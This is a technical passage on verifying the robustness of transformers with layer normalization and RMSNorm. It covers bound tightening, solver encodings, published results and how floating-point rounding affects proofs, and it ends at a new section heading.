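Shi and colleagues measured the effect of dividing by the standard deviation in small transformers that classify sentiment. They trained models from scratch with standard layer normalization, with no normalization, and with a version that keeps the centering, gain and bias but omits this division. The standard design has one normalization after the word vectors and two more in each transformer layer, so a one-layer model has three and a two-layer model has five.

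The verifier used linear bounds and perturbed the vector of one word at a time. The table gives radii in $\ell_2$ distance, averaged over the choice of word and over ten correctly classified test examples. SST is a set of sentences and phrases labeled by sentiment.

| Dataset and depth | Normalization | Accuracy | Certified radius | Upper limit from word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | standard | 91.7% | 0.019 | 15.384 |
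| | none | 91.4% | 0.447 | 0.905 |
| | centering only | 91.5% | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | standard | 92.0% | 0.002 | 15.507 |
| | none | 91.5% | 0.154 | 1.042 |
| | centering only | 91.5% | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| SST, 1 layer | standard | 83.0% | 0.013 | 15.630 |
| | none | 83.0% | 0.447 | 0.628 |
| | centering only | 83.2% | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | standard | 82.5% | 0.003 | 15.649 |
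| | none | 83.5% | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| | centering only | 83.5% | 0.315 | 0.628 |

Removing the division increased the certified radius by a factor of about 25 for the one-layer Yelp model and 35 for the one-layer SST model. Bonaert and colleagues got a similar average gain, a factor of 28, from a new verifier. Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, and on SST it was slightly higher without the division. Models with no normalization had about the same certified radii as those with centering only, as expected if the division causes the difficulty.

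The penalty grows with depth. On Yelp, a second layer cut the certified radius roughly tenfold with standard normalization but only about threefold with centering only. On SST the reductions were about fourfold and 1.4-fold. (The smallest radii have only one significant digit, so these ratios are rough.)

Division by a standard deviation is not the only cause of loose bounds in deep transformers. Shi and colleagues also ran interval bounds on the centering-only Yelp models, which omit this division, and the average radius still fell from 0.00031 with one layer to 0.00000022 with two and 0.0000000007 with three. That loss must come from other operations, such as attention.

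The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the true radius. Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement for the original and kept the closest one that changed the predicted label. The distance between the two word vectors is an upper limit because a perturbation of that size is known to change the label. This limit is often weak, since some vector between words may change the label at a much smaller distance.

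With standard normalization these limits are about 15, and for the other models they are about 1 or less. The distances may not be comparable across models, so the larger limits don't necessarily show that the standard models are much more robust. A standard model first normalizes its word vectors, so multiplying all of its input vectors by ten would hardly change its predictions but would make every distance ten times larger. The limits are also nearly the same for both datasets and both depths, which suggests that they mostly reflect how far apart the word vectors are.

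Dividing the certified radius by the upper limit gives a fairer comparison because it cancels the scale. For the one-layer Yelp models, the certified radius is on average 48% of the limit with centering only and 0.13% with standard normalization, a gap of several hundred times instead of 25. The average true radius is between 0.483 and 1.005 for the centering-only model, but could be anywhere from 0.019 to 15.4 for the standard model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the penalty comes from loose bounds and how much from real steepness.

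The printed tangent rule for the square has a max where it should have a min. The same mistake in the code could have made the standard models look worse, but the code probably used the correct rule, since the reported radii are mostly positive. With the printed rule, the bounds would be loose even with no perturbation. For the vector (3, −1, −2, 0), the tangent for the first coordinate would touch the square at 6 and equal 0 at 3, so the lower bound on the variance would be 1.25 instead of 3.5. Errors of that size in every normalization would probably make most proofs fail at any radius.

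The models in this comparison are small, with vectors of 256 coordinates and at most two layers. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly. In their main experiments, they used only centering, as does *STR-Cert* (2024), a verifier for text recognition models.

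## Tighter bounds from the geometry of the normalized vector

At ε = 2, the interval chain gives an upper bound of 1,897 on the first output of layer normalization, although no input produces a value above 1.73. A verifier can derive the smaller bound from the geometry of the centered vector, whatever the perturbation set.

### Limits on the output

Let $c$ be a centered vector with $n$ coordinates. Its coordinates sum to zero, so all of them except $c_i$ sum to $-c_i$. For a fixed sum, the squares of $n-1$ numbers add up to the least when the numbers are equal, and their total is then $c_i^2/(n-1)$. Therefore

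$$n\sigma^2\;\ge\;c_i^2+\frac{c_i^2}{n-1}=\frac{n}{n-1}\,c_i^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |c_i|\le\sqrt{n-1}\;\sigma.$$

The divisor is never smaller than σ, whether δ is under the root or outside it. Dividing and then applying the gain and bias gives

$$|y_i-\beta_i|\;\le\;|\gamma_i|\sqrt{n-1}.$$

For RMSNorm, the squares $x_i^2$ sum to $nq$, so $|x_i|\le\sqrt{nq}$ and $|y_i|\le|\gamma_i|\sqrt n$. This bound and the one for layer normalization hold for every input and every δ. With δ = 0, layer normalization reaches its bound when all coordinates but one are equal, and RMSNorm does when all coordinates but one are zero.

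A verifier can intersect its computed range with these limits after every normalization. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, plain interval bounds reached a width of about $10^{15}$ in BERT-tiny, a language model with 128 coordinates per token. With γ = 1, these limits cap the width at $2\sqrt{127}\approx22.5$.

A verifier cannot prove that a prediction is stable from these limits alone, because they are the same for every input. If it could prove a label using only the limits for the last normalization, the same proof would work for any other input, and the network would have to give every input that label. The limits also apply only where the network normalizes. If a skip connection carries the unnormalized vector around the layer, that vector's range can keep growing.

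The limits on individual coordinates describe a box much larger than the set of possible outputs. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the squares of the outputs add up to at most $n$, so only one coordinate can be near its limit of $\pm\sqrt{n-1}$ at a time. If the next layer computes a weighted sum with weights $w_j$, the box bounds the sum by $\sqrt{n-1}\sum_j|w_j|$, while the limit on the squares bounds it by $\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2$. For 768 coordinates and weights of 1 or −1, these bounds are about 21,270 and 768. A verifier can therefore get a much tighter bound by keeping the limit on the vector's length.

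*Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds on vector length to monitor the internal states of language models. It places the output, after subtracting β, in a shell with an inner and an outer radius, assuming that the divisor stays away from zero. Only the inner radius needs that assumption, because when the input is nearly a constant vector, δ makes up most of the divisor and the output of layer normalization can shrink to zero.

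### Better bounds on the standard deviation

The interval chain's lower bound on σ is too small because it lets every centered coordinate approach zero independently. A cheap improvement treats the vector as a whole. The standard deviation is the length of the centered vector divided by $\sqrt n$. If the input moves from $x_0$ to $x_0+h$, the centered vector moves by at most the length of $h$, since centering never lengthens a vector. The reverse triangle inequality says that the lengths of two vectors differ by no more than the length of their difference. Therefore

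$$|\sigma(x_0+h)-\sigma(x_0)|\;\le\;\frac{\|h\|_2}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;r$$

if each coordinate changes by at most $r$. In the example, σ is $\sqrt{3.5}\approx1.871$ at the center, so at ε = 0.5 it is at least 1.371. The only cost is one standard deviation and one subtraction.

For a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length ε, the standard deviation is at least $\sigma(x_0)-\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. This bound is exact when it is nonnegative, because a perturbation that shrinks the centered vector along its own direction attains it.

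For a box, the verifier can compute the minimum exactly. The variance is the smallest mean squared distance from the coordinates to any single number $c$, and the best $c$ is the mean. Minimizing the variance over the box therefore means minimizing over both $x$ and $c$, in either order. Once $c$ is fixed, each coordinate can move as close to $c$ as its interval $[l_i,u_i]$ allows, so

$$\min_{x\in\text{box}}\sigma^2(x)\;=\;\min_c\;\frac1n\sum_i \operatorname{dist}\bigl(c,[l_i,u_i]\bigr)^2.$$

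The distance is zero when the interval contains $c$, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer endpoint. This leaves a convex function of $c$ alone. If no single value lies in every interval, the best $c$ is the average of the nearer endpoints of the intervals that do not contain $c$.

At ε = 0.5 the four intervals are [2.5, 3.5], [−1.5, −0.5], [−2.5, −1.5] and [−0.5, 0.5]. The best $c$ lies in the last interval, so it equals (2.5 − 0.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1/6. The distances from $c$ to the four intervals are 7/3, 2/3, 5/3 and 0, so the smallest variance is 2.167 and the smallest standard deviation is 1.472.

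| Lower bound on σ | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval chain | 1.293 | 0.791 | 0 |
| Reverse triangle inequality | 1.371 | 0.871 | 0 |
| Exact minimum over the box | 1.472 | 1.080 | 0.354 |

We can find $c$ by sorting the endpoints, so the calculation takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps. Statisticians faced the same problem when they had only ranges for their measurements. Ferson, Ginzburg and colleagues, in *Exact Bounds on Finite Populations of Interval Data*, gave a quadratic-time algorithm for the minimum variance and proved that finding the maximum is NP-hard in general. The variance is convex, so its maximum over a box is at a corner, but a box has $2^n$ corners. The worst case may be rare, since *The NP-hard problem of computing the maximal sample variance over interval data* (2019) describes an algorithm that finds the maximum in almost linear time with high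 probability. A verifier can also use the sound upper bound $\sigma(x_0)+r$, which is 2.371 in the example at ε = 0.5, where the true maximum of $\sigma$ is 2.291.

The exact minimum helps more in a wide layer, where centering almost doubles the radius of each interval. Suppose the coordinates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and each can change by up to 0.5. The interval chain gives a lower bound of about 0.39 on σ, the reverse triangle inequality gives 0.5, and the exact minimum is about 0.65. If each coordinate can change by up to 1, the three values are about 0.11, 0 and 0.39. Either of the first two bounds can be the larger, so a verifier that computes both should keep the larger one.

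Deeper in the network, the minimum variance is exact only for the box, which may contain vectors that no input produces. If the verifier uses a zonotope, it can minimize the variance over the generators' coefficients. This is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time but takes much more computation than sorting.

### Ranges from monotonicity

For ε = 0.5, interval division gives an upper bound of 2.55 on the first output, even with the exact minimum of σ, because it bounds the numerator and the divisor separately although they share a coordinate. For RMSNorm over a box, separating out the shared coordinate removes this error completely.

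Let $S_i$ be the sum of the squares of all coordinates except $x_i$, and take γ = 1. Then

$$y_i=\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{(x_i^2+S_i)/n+\delta}}.$$

With $S_i$ fixed, the derivative of $y_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $(S_i/n+\delta)$ divided by the cube of the divisor. This is never negative, so $y_i$ never decreases as $x_i$ grows. With $x_i$ fixed, a larger $S_i$ moves $y_i$ toward zero. Therefore $y_i$ is largest at $x_i=u_i$, with $S_i$ as small as possible if $u_i$ is positive and as large as possible if $u_i$ is negative. It is smallest at $x_i=l_i$, with $S_i$ as large as possible if $l_i$ is positive and as small as possible if $l_i$ is negative. The coordinates of a box vary independently, so all these combinations occur and the range is exact.

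In the example at ε = 0.5, the upper end has $x_1=3.5$ and $S_1=0.25+2.25+0=2.5$, so the mean square is 14.75/4 and the output is 1.82. The lower end has $x_1=2.5$ and $S_1=8.75$, which gives an output of 1.29. The rule needs little more computation than the interval chain, because the verifier can add up the smallest and largest squares once and then subtract one term for each coordinate.

Apart from gain and bias, layer normalization is RMSNorm applied to the centered vector. A verifier can therefore apply the RMSNorm rule to the ranges of the centered coordinates. This is sound but not exact, because the box formed by those ranges also contains vectors whose coordinates do not sum to zero. The output limit removes some of the resulting looseness in the bounds.

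| Bounds on the first output, ε = 0.5 | Layer normalization | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Interval chain | [0.90, 2.90] | [1.09, 2.37] |
| Monotonicity | [1.12, 1.89] | [1.29, 1.82] |
| Monotonicity and output limit | [1.12, 1.73] | [1.29, 1.82] |
| Linear bounds, tuned planes | [1.30, 2.00] | [1.29, 2.01] |
| True range | [1.39, 1.70] | [1.29, 1.82] |

For layer normalization, the best lower bound comes from the linear method and the best upper bound from the output limit. Combining them gives [1.30, 1.73], which is close to the true range. The limit is tight here because the vector has only four coordinates. With 768 coordinates, the limit is 27.7, far above most outputs.

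The exact upper end for layer normalization takes more work. For any positive τ, the inputs with $c_i\ge\tau\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}$ form a convex set, so a verifier can search for the largest τ that some input in the box achieves by solving a convex problem at each step. It must repeat the search for each of the $n$ outputs. The lower end is harder to find when the output is positive throughout the box, because the minimum is then at a corner.

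Even exact intervals for each output don't capture how the outputs depend on one another, which linear bounds and zonotopes partly do. A verifier can combine either with the intervals, relaxing later operations over those intervals.

### Output limits inside polynomial zonotopes

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* combines the output limits with a more expressive kind of set. A polynomial zonotope may multiply a generator by a product of scaling numbers instead of just one, so it can represent products exactly. For the diamond of $(a_1,a_2)$ pairs from the two-neuron example,

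$$a_1a_2=(3+0.5e_1+0.5e_2)(1+0.5e_1-0.5e_2)=3+2e_1-e_2+0.25e_1^2-0.25e_2^2,$$

with no relaxation error. A constrained polynomial zonotope also has equations that the scaling numbers must satisfy. In a transformer, such an equation can say that the attention weights of a token sum to 1.

The method still has to approximate layer normalization. It uses a Taylor expansion, a polynomial that matches the function's value and derivatives at the center, and adds separate error generators for the remainder. It then shrinks these generators so that each output stays within the limit $|\gamma_i|\sqrt{n-1}$. The next table shows the average width of the output bounds for a small two-layer transformer, with and without the two constraints.

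| Constraints | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| Normalization limit only | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Attention weights sum to 1 only | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| Both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The normalization limit has no effect at ε = 0.01 but keeps the bounds from exploding at ε = 0.1. Their width hardly changes between 0.02 and 0.1, which suggests that the limits have mostly replaced the computed bounds and that the bounds retain little information about the input.

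The rule for shrinking the error generators is not sound as printed. It deletes a coordinate's error generator when the polynomial part already covers the allowed range. Take two coordinates $e+f_1$ and $e+f_2$, where $e$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ each lie in [−1, 1], and suppose the allowed range of both coordinates is also [−1, 1]. Since $e$ alone covers that range, the rule deletes $f_1$ and $f_2$, which makes the two coordinates equal. But $e=0.5$, $f_1=-0.5$ and $f_2=0.5$ give the pair (0, 1), which is within the allowed ranges. Each coordinate still has the right range, but the two are wrongly treated as equal, and a later subtraction could lead to a false proof. A verifier can avoid this by replacing the whole coordinate with a plain interval when it applies the allowed range.

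Passing these sets through a network one layer at a time does not scale. In a four-layer synthetic model at ε = 0.005, the method proved that a token's largest attention weight stays on the same token in 12.5% of cases in the third layer and in none in the fourth. The paper's larger experiments instead replace all the preceding layers with a single linear approximation, using their Jacobian at the unperturbed input. The verifier then needs a bound on the approximation error over the whole perturbation set.

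That error bound is a sampled estimate. The method computes the Jacobian at 30 perturbed points, takes the largest change, and applies a safety factor of 1.5 for BERT-tiny or 2 for GPT-2. A closed-form bound based on Lipschitz constants is at least 75 times larger in the reported comparison. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* presents the small ratio of the estimate to the closed-form bound as support for the estimate, but an estimate can be below a valid upper bound and still be too small to bound the error.

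The next table gives the percentage of examples for which the method certified the model's output, and the percentage for which random sampling and gradient attacks did not change it. The output is the sentiment label of a sentence for BERT-tiny and the most likely next token for GPT-2.

| Model | ε | Certified | Survived the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, 4.4 million parameters | 0.0005 | 98% | 99% |
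| | 0.001 | 97% | 98% |
| | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

The calculations took 0.7 seconds per example for BERT-tiny and about 22 seconds for GPT-2. Both models are far larger than the transformers of Shi and colleagues, but the certificates are not proofs. With an earlier safety factor of 1.5, the method certified two GPT-2 examples on which an attack then succeeded. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures but doesn't rule out others. For GPT-2, the method also uses sampling to bound the scores of all but the top 20 tokens.

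Other certificates in the paper are wrong even with the final settings. One test checked whether a token in GPT-2's first layer keeps at least a fifth of its attention on a chosen token. At ε = 0.005, the method certified 85.4% of these cases, but only 44.8% survived the attacks. A sound method cannot certify a case that an attack has broken, so at least 40% of the cases have a false certificate. In the fourth layer of the synthetic model, the method certified 85% of the attention cases at ε = 0.005, but only 80% survived.

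### Tuning the tangent points

The same geometry can tighten linear bounds without a new kind of set. The variance is a convex function of the input, so its tangent plane at any point is a sound lower bound. Verifiers usually take the tangent at the center of the perturbation set. If they instead take it at the point in the set where the variance is smallest, the linear bound has the same minimum over the set as the variance.

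At ε = 2, that point is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) and the bound is

$$\sigma^2(x)\;\ge\;0.25x_1-0.25x_3-0.125.$$

Its minimum over the perturbation set is 0.125, whereas requiring every square's lower bound to be nonnegative gave zero. That requirement was stricter than necessary, because the square root needs only a nonnegative lower bound on the average of the squares.

The best tangent for the variance is not necessarily the best for the output. At ε = 0.5, suppose the verifier uses the exact variance range [2.17, 5.25] and tunes the weight between the two product planes. Tangents at the point of smallest variance then give an upper bound of 2.00 on the first output, while midpoint tangents give 1.95. Tuning the tangents and the planes together gives 1.91. The verifier should therefore adjust the tangent points to tighten the final bound.

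α-CROWN, a version of CROWN, tunes its bounding lines by gradient descent and must recalculate the bounds after each adjustment. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that it took 11 to 12 seconds per sentence on a modified BERT-tiny and verified eight or nine of ten sentences, depending on ε. The experiment replaced an activation function that the verifier did not support and ran on a single processor with untuned optimizer settings, so a better setup might be faster.

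### Splitting ranges

Splitting a range into parts removes relaxation error that remains however the bounding lines are chosen. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* presents GenBaB, a method that first tries ordinary linear bounds and splits only if they fail. It then keeps a pool of unsettled cases, each with its own ranges for the neurons. At each step, it takes a case from the pool, splits one neuron's range in two, and computes new bounds for each part. It discards any part whose lower bound is positive and returns the rest to the pool. Verification succeeds when the pool is empty and fails if a time limit runs out first.

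For a ReLU, the only useful place to split is zero, where the function bends. Curved functions have no such point, so GenBaB searches for the split that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It does this in advance for many ranges and stores the answers in a table, so looking up a split during verification takes almost no time. To choose which neuron to split, it uses existing linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the result.

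For the reciprocal on $[l,u]$, the area between the chord and the midpoint tangent is

$$\frac{(u-l)^3}{2lu(l+u)},$$

and the best split is at $\sqrt{lu}$. On [0.01, 4] the area is 198. Splitting in the middle reduces the total to 98, while splitting at 0.2 reduces it to 16. A good choice of split matters most when the divisor may be small, as in a normalization layer. One split of the divisor also tightens the relaxation of the reciprocal that all $n$ outputs share.

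Splitting the divisor's range does not immediately remove a false zero, because if the range starts at $\sqrt\delta$, one part still starts there and allows a huge reciprocal. GenBaB includes each split as an extra constraint when it computes bounds, which helps if the verifier can show that no input reaches that part. The exact minimum variance can rule out divisor values near $\sqrt\delta$ before any splitting.

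GenBaB's clearest gain was on a four-layer network with sine activations and 100 neurons per layer, where it raised the share of verified cases from 4% to 60%. It also handles the products and divisions in vision transformers, but we can't infer from the sine result how much its splitting helps with normalization.

### Encoding the network exactly

An exact method uses an optimization solver to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with the network's equations as constraints. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Attention Networks More Robust?*, did this for small transformers. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Binary variables encode the order of the attention scores and indicate which tokens have positive weight. The products inside attention and sparsemax's division by the number of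 positive-weight tokens become quadratic constraints.

Their encoding doesn't cover standard layer normalization. They used the version without the division, as Shi and colleagues did in their main experiments. A one-layer sparsemax model was 98.3% accurate on their task with this version and 98.0% accurate with standard layer normalization.

The task was to predict, from one second of driving data, whether a car would leave its lane to the left or the right. The networks had about 1,600 neurons. Even with only the last of ten time steps perturbed, the encoding of a one-layer transformer had roughly 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. The solver averaged 2,367 seconds per example over five examples, and some runs reached the time limit of about an hour.

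Two changes reduced the average to 223 seconds. One searches small perturbations first and widens the search only if it finds no counterexample. The other uses monotonicity, much like the exact rule for RMSNorm. A sparsemax weight grows with its own score and falls as the other scores grow, so combining the lowest value of its own score with the highest values of the others gives a sound lower bound on the weight.

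Liao and colleagues compared transformers with ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size. In 100 tests with an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.01, the feed-forward networks' predictions never changed, while the transformers' predictions stayed the same in 69. The transformers were generally more accurate, so higher accuracy did not indicate greater robustness on this task.

The same kind of solver could represent standard layer normalization. With γ = 1, β = 0 and a positive divisor $D$, the exact constraints are

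$$D^2=\frac1n\sum_j c_j^2+\delta,\qquad y_iD=c_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Each normalized vector adds $n+1$ quadratic equations, and the equations for all $n$ outputs share the variable $D$. A solver handles such equations by splitting the variables' ranges, so it needs finite and preferably narrow starting ranges. The exact minimum variance gives a lower bound on $D$, and the output limits give a range for each $y_i$. Adding the constraints that the outputs sum to zero and that their squares sum to at most $n$ excludes no possible output, but lets the solver discard impossible combinations sooner. An exact proof for a wide transformer would probably still take far too long, since the solver took minutes on a 1,600-neuron network without this division.

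## Rounding errors and machine-checked rules

The bounds so far apply to a network computed in exact real arithmetic. The program that runs the network rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function, and a bound proved over the real numbers can be false for it.

The activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases as $x$ increases over the real numbers, but rounding can make it decrease in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic (float32). Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example in which it falls from 0.9375 at $x=15$ to 0.93749994 at $x=15.0000029$.

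RMSNorm can go wrong in the same way, because each coordinate appears in both the numerator and the divisor. For the vector $(x,0)$ with γ = 1 and δ = 0, the first output should be √2 ≈ 1.414 for every positive $x$. At $x=1.07$, a program that keeps three significant digits computes a square of 1.14, a mean square of 0.570, a divisor of 0.755 and an output of 1.42. At $x=1.08$, the same steps give 1.17, 0.585, 0.765 and 1.41. The output falls even though $x$ increases, and 1.42 is above the limit of $\sqrt n$. A verifier that uses the monotonicity rule or the output limits of the previous section therefore has to add a margin for rounding.

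Float32 carries about seven digits, so the margin is usually small, but a proof whose final lower bound is barely above zero can still fail. Manino and colleagues report that most neural network verifiers, including the VNN-COMP entrants, reason about real-valued networks, and that earlier studies found numerical discrepancies large enough to invalidate many of their proofs. Counterexamples can fail too. Manino and colleagues had to drop 2 of 208 properties when they translated competition networks into C, because the known counterexamples no longer worked.

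### Cancellation in the variance

Of the two variance formulas, the one that subtracts the squared mean from the mean square can lose every correct digit in floating point.

Add 10,000 to each coordinate of the running example, which gives $x=(10003,\,9999,\,9998,\,10000)$. The variance is still 3.5. Float32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so the program rounds the squares to

$$100{,}060{,}008,\qquad 99{,}980{,}000,\qquad 99{,}960{,}000,\qquad 100{,}000{,}000.$$

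Adding these from left to right, with rounding, gives 400,000,000 and a mean square of 100,000,000. The squared mean is also 100,000,000, so the computed variance is 0. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, the first output is then $3/\sqrt\delta\approx949$ instead of 1.60. In the other formula, the mean is subtracted first, which gives the exact deviations 3, −1, −2 and 0 and a variance of 3.5.

The result can also be negative. For the vector (12004, 12002), whose variance is 1, the same float32 calculation gives −16, and its square root evaluates to NaN.

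Rounding the mean square changes it by up to about $u\mu^2$, where $u$, the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error of a single rounding. This error is as large as the variance when the mean is about $1/\sqrt u$ times the standard deviation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists $u$ for the number formats that language models use, and this ratio can be calculated from those values.

| Format | Unit roundoff $u$ | Mean ÷ standard deviation at which the error matches the variance |
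|---|---|---|
| float32 | $2^{-24}$ | 4,096 |
| float16 | $2^{-11}$ | 45 |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | 16 |
| 8-bit (e4m3) | $2^{-4}$ | 4 |

A program that stores its vectors in bfloat16 but computes the statistics in float32 avoids most of this.

The formula with squared deviations can't give a negative variance, but it is still inexact. If rounding shifts the computed mean by $e$, every deviation shifts by $e$ and the variance grows by $e^2$. Near 10,000, float32 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so $e$ can easily be 0.0005, which adds only about 0.00000024 to the variance. But if the true variance is close to zero, the program divides the shifted deviation by about $\sqrt\delta\approx0.0032$, which changes the output by about 0.15.

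RMSNorm subtracts nothing, so its computed mean square has a small relative error. Even if the program adds 4,096 squares one after another in float32, that error is at most about 0.0002.

In float16, a smoothing constant δ of $10^{-8}$ rounds to zero, so the divisor is no longer guaranteed to be positive.

### Outward rounding

The standard remedy is outward rounding. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so each interval still contains the exact result. For example, outward rounding to three digits gives the interval [0.333, 0.334] for the reciprocal of 3.

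Outward rounding in float32 puts the shifted vector's mean square in [100,000,000, 100,000,016] and its variance, computed by subtracting the squared mean, in [0, 16]. The variance interval contains both the true value of 3.5 and the program's result of 0. The resulting upper bound on the first output is about 949, which is correct for this program because it outputs 949.

The interval contains the program's result because ordinary rounding never goes below the rounded-down value or above the rounded-up one. This works only if the verifier performs the program's operations in the same order and with no more precision. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers would compute a variance of exactly 3.5 with either formula and report an output of 1.60, which is right for the real-valued network but wrong for the float32 program. If the verifier rearranges the calculation, such as by merging the mean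 and the subtraction into one matrix, it needs a separate bound on the resulting difference.

Rounding down can turn a tiny positive lower bound on the variance into zero or a negative number. The exact variance is never negative, so the verifier can replace a negative bound with zero, and δ still keeps the divisor positive. But if the program computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the squared mean, rounding may make the result negative, and the verifier must prove that this cannot happen before using zero as the bound.

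Outward rounding also depends on knowing how accurate each operation is. The floating-point standard IEEE 754 requires a correctly rounded square root, which is the exact root rounded once. Manino and colleagues point out that the 1999 C standard leaves the accuracy of mathematical functions, including the square root, to the implementation. A verifier for C code therefore needs an error bound for the library the program uses. The C library musl, for instance, guarantees a correctly rounded float32 root.

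### Rounding after folding

Folding batch normalization into a linear layer gives the same function only in exact arithmetic. For example, a neuron $a=x$ might have a stored mean of 2, a stored variance of 9, γ = 1, β = 0 and δ = 0. If we again keep three digits, the separate layer computes (8 − 2)/3 = 2.00 at $x=8$. The folded layer has a weight of 0.333 and a bias of −0.666. It multiplies 8 by 0.333, rounds the product to 2.66, and adds the bias to get 1.99.

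The difference comes partly from the order of the operations and partly from the folded weight, which is no longer exactly 1/3. It grows when the stored mean is large compared with the stored standard deviation. With a mean of 100 and a scale of 100, the folded layer subtracts numbers near 10,000, where adjacent float32 values are about 0.001 apart. The two versions can then differ by about 0.001 even when the output is close to zero.

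Engineers can avoid the problem by verifying the version they deploy. Otherwise, the proof needs a margin larger than the largest difference between the verified and deployed versions over the perturbation set.

### How rounding errors pass through a normalization

A verifier can also keep the real-valued bounds and add a bound on the accumulated rounding error. Song gives a general rule for one operation $o$. Let $x$ be the exact input and $\hat x$ the input that the program actually has. Suppose the program's result $\hat o(\hat x)$ is within $u\,|o(\hat x)|+\eta$ of the exact result for that input, where η covers very small numbers, and suppose the exact function changes by at most Λ between $x$ and $\hat x$. Then

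$$|\hat o(\hat x)-o(x)|\;\le\;(1+u)\,\Lambda+u\,|o(x)|+\eta.$$

The first term is the error inherited from earlier operations, and the rest is error that the current operation adds. Song states that RMSNorm and layer normalization both follow this rule. For both, Λ comes from the local Lipschitz constant. In the running example, suppose earlier rounding has moved each coordinate of (3, −1, −2, 0) by up to 0.01, so the vector has moved a straight-line distance of at most 0.02. The standard deviation stays above 1.86, so Λ is at most 0.0108. If the program computes the layer to within a relative error of $2^{-8}$, the first output is within about 0.017 of its exact value, 1.60.

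If the variance were near zero, Λ could be as large as $0.02/\sqrt\delta\approx6.3$. Bounding the rounding error therefore requires the same lower bound on the variance as bounding the perturbation does.

Song uses the rule to check whether a company's language model service really ran the advertised model. On 1.96 million rows from operations other than matrix multiplication, no honest computation fell outside the error bounds. The check compares each block of the computation with a reference that starts from the program's own inputs, so errors don't build up from block to block. Errors do build up in a proof about a whole network, where each normalization can multiply them by its local Lipschitz constant.

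Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derives a formula specifically for layer normalization. Ignoring terms of order $u^2$, the length of the rounding error is at most

$$u\,\max_i|\gamma_i|\;\frac{\delta+2\sigma^2}{(\sigma^2+\delta)^{3/2}}\;a\,\|x\|_2 .$$

The constant $a$ depends on the implementation and the number of coordinates. The fraction is about 1.07 at a variance of 3.5 and 316 at a variance of zero. Because the formula contains the length of $x$ before centering, adding 10,000 to every coordinate raises the bound by a factor of about 5,000, even though the exact output stays the same.

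This is an estimate, not a sound bound, because $a$ has no stated value and the formula omits the smaller terms. It also doesn't apply to a program that subtracts the squared mean, because that program's error grows with the square of the mean, while the formula grows only in proportion to the length of $x$.

Baek combined this estimate with similar ones for attention and skip connections, and the total correlated with the measured error in all 18 GPT-2 runs. A controller based on this total raises δ in the layers most at risk. The worst error with the controller was 0.0031, compared with 0.0085 when the same number of interventions were made in random layers. However, a proof made with the original δ would not cover the adjusted network.

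### Software verifiers on normalization code

Software verifiers avoid the gap between real and floating-point numbers by analyzing the program itself. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs, each with a property known to be true or false. They ran eight such verifiers on it, giving each 900 seconds of processor time per program.

The benchmark includes 86 properties of single layers with 2 to 10 coordinates, and half of the properties are true. Twelve concern batch normalization, with four on whether the output is monotone and eight on a symmetry. Another twelve concern layer normalization, with eight on monotonicity and four on the norm of the output. The results for all 86 follow.

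| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | 72 | 0 | 14 |
| CBMC | 69 | 7 | 10 |
| Pinaka | 59 | 13 | 14 |
| PeSCo | 36 | 0 | 50 |
| CPAChecker | 27 | 0 | 59 |
| UAutomizer | 23 | 8 | 55 |
| DIVINE | 5 | 0 | 81 |
| 2LS | 0 | 0 | 86 |

Manino and colleagues don't report normalization results separately, but ESBMC left only 14 layer properties unsolved, so it must have solved at least 10 of the 24 on normalization. These properties were probably among the harder ones, because several verifiers support the C mathematical library poorly and the normalization programs appear to call it. About 44% of the layer programs do, which matches the 38 programs for the two normalizations and softmax.

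All the incorrect verdicts in this table are false alarms, in which the verifier reported a violation of a true property. CBMC often treats the result of a mathematical function as an arbitrary number, sometimes limited to a plausible range, so it reports violations that can't happen. When Manino and colleagues gave CBMC musl's source code for these functions, its incorrect verdicts on the full benchmark fell from 121 to 25, but its correct verdicts also fell, from 371 to 354.

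None of these tools is close to verifying a transformer. The average verifier solved fewer than 10% of the properties in each category of complete networks, and those networks were small. Newer versions sometimes do worse. The 2024 version of ESBMC solved 162 of the 912 properties, the 2025 version solved 231 (with ten incorrect verdicts), and the 2026 version solved 114.

### What Lean proves about layer normalization

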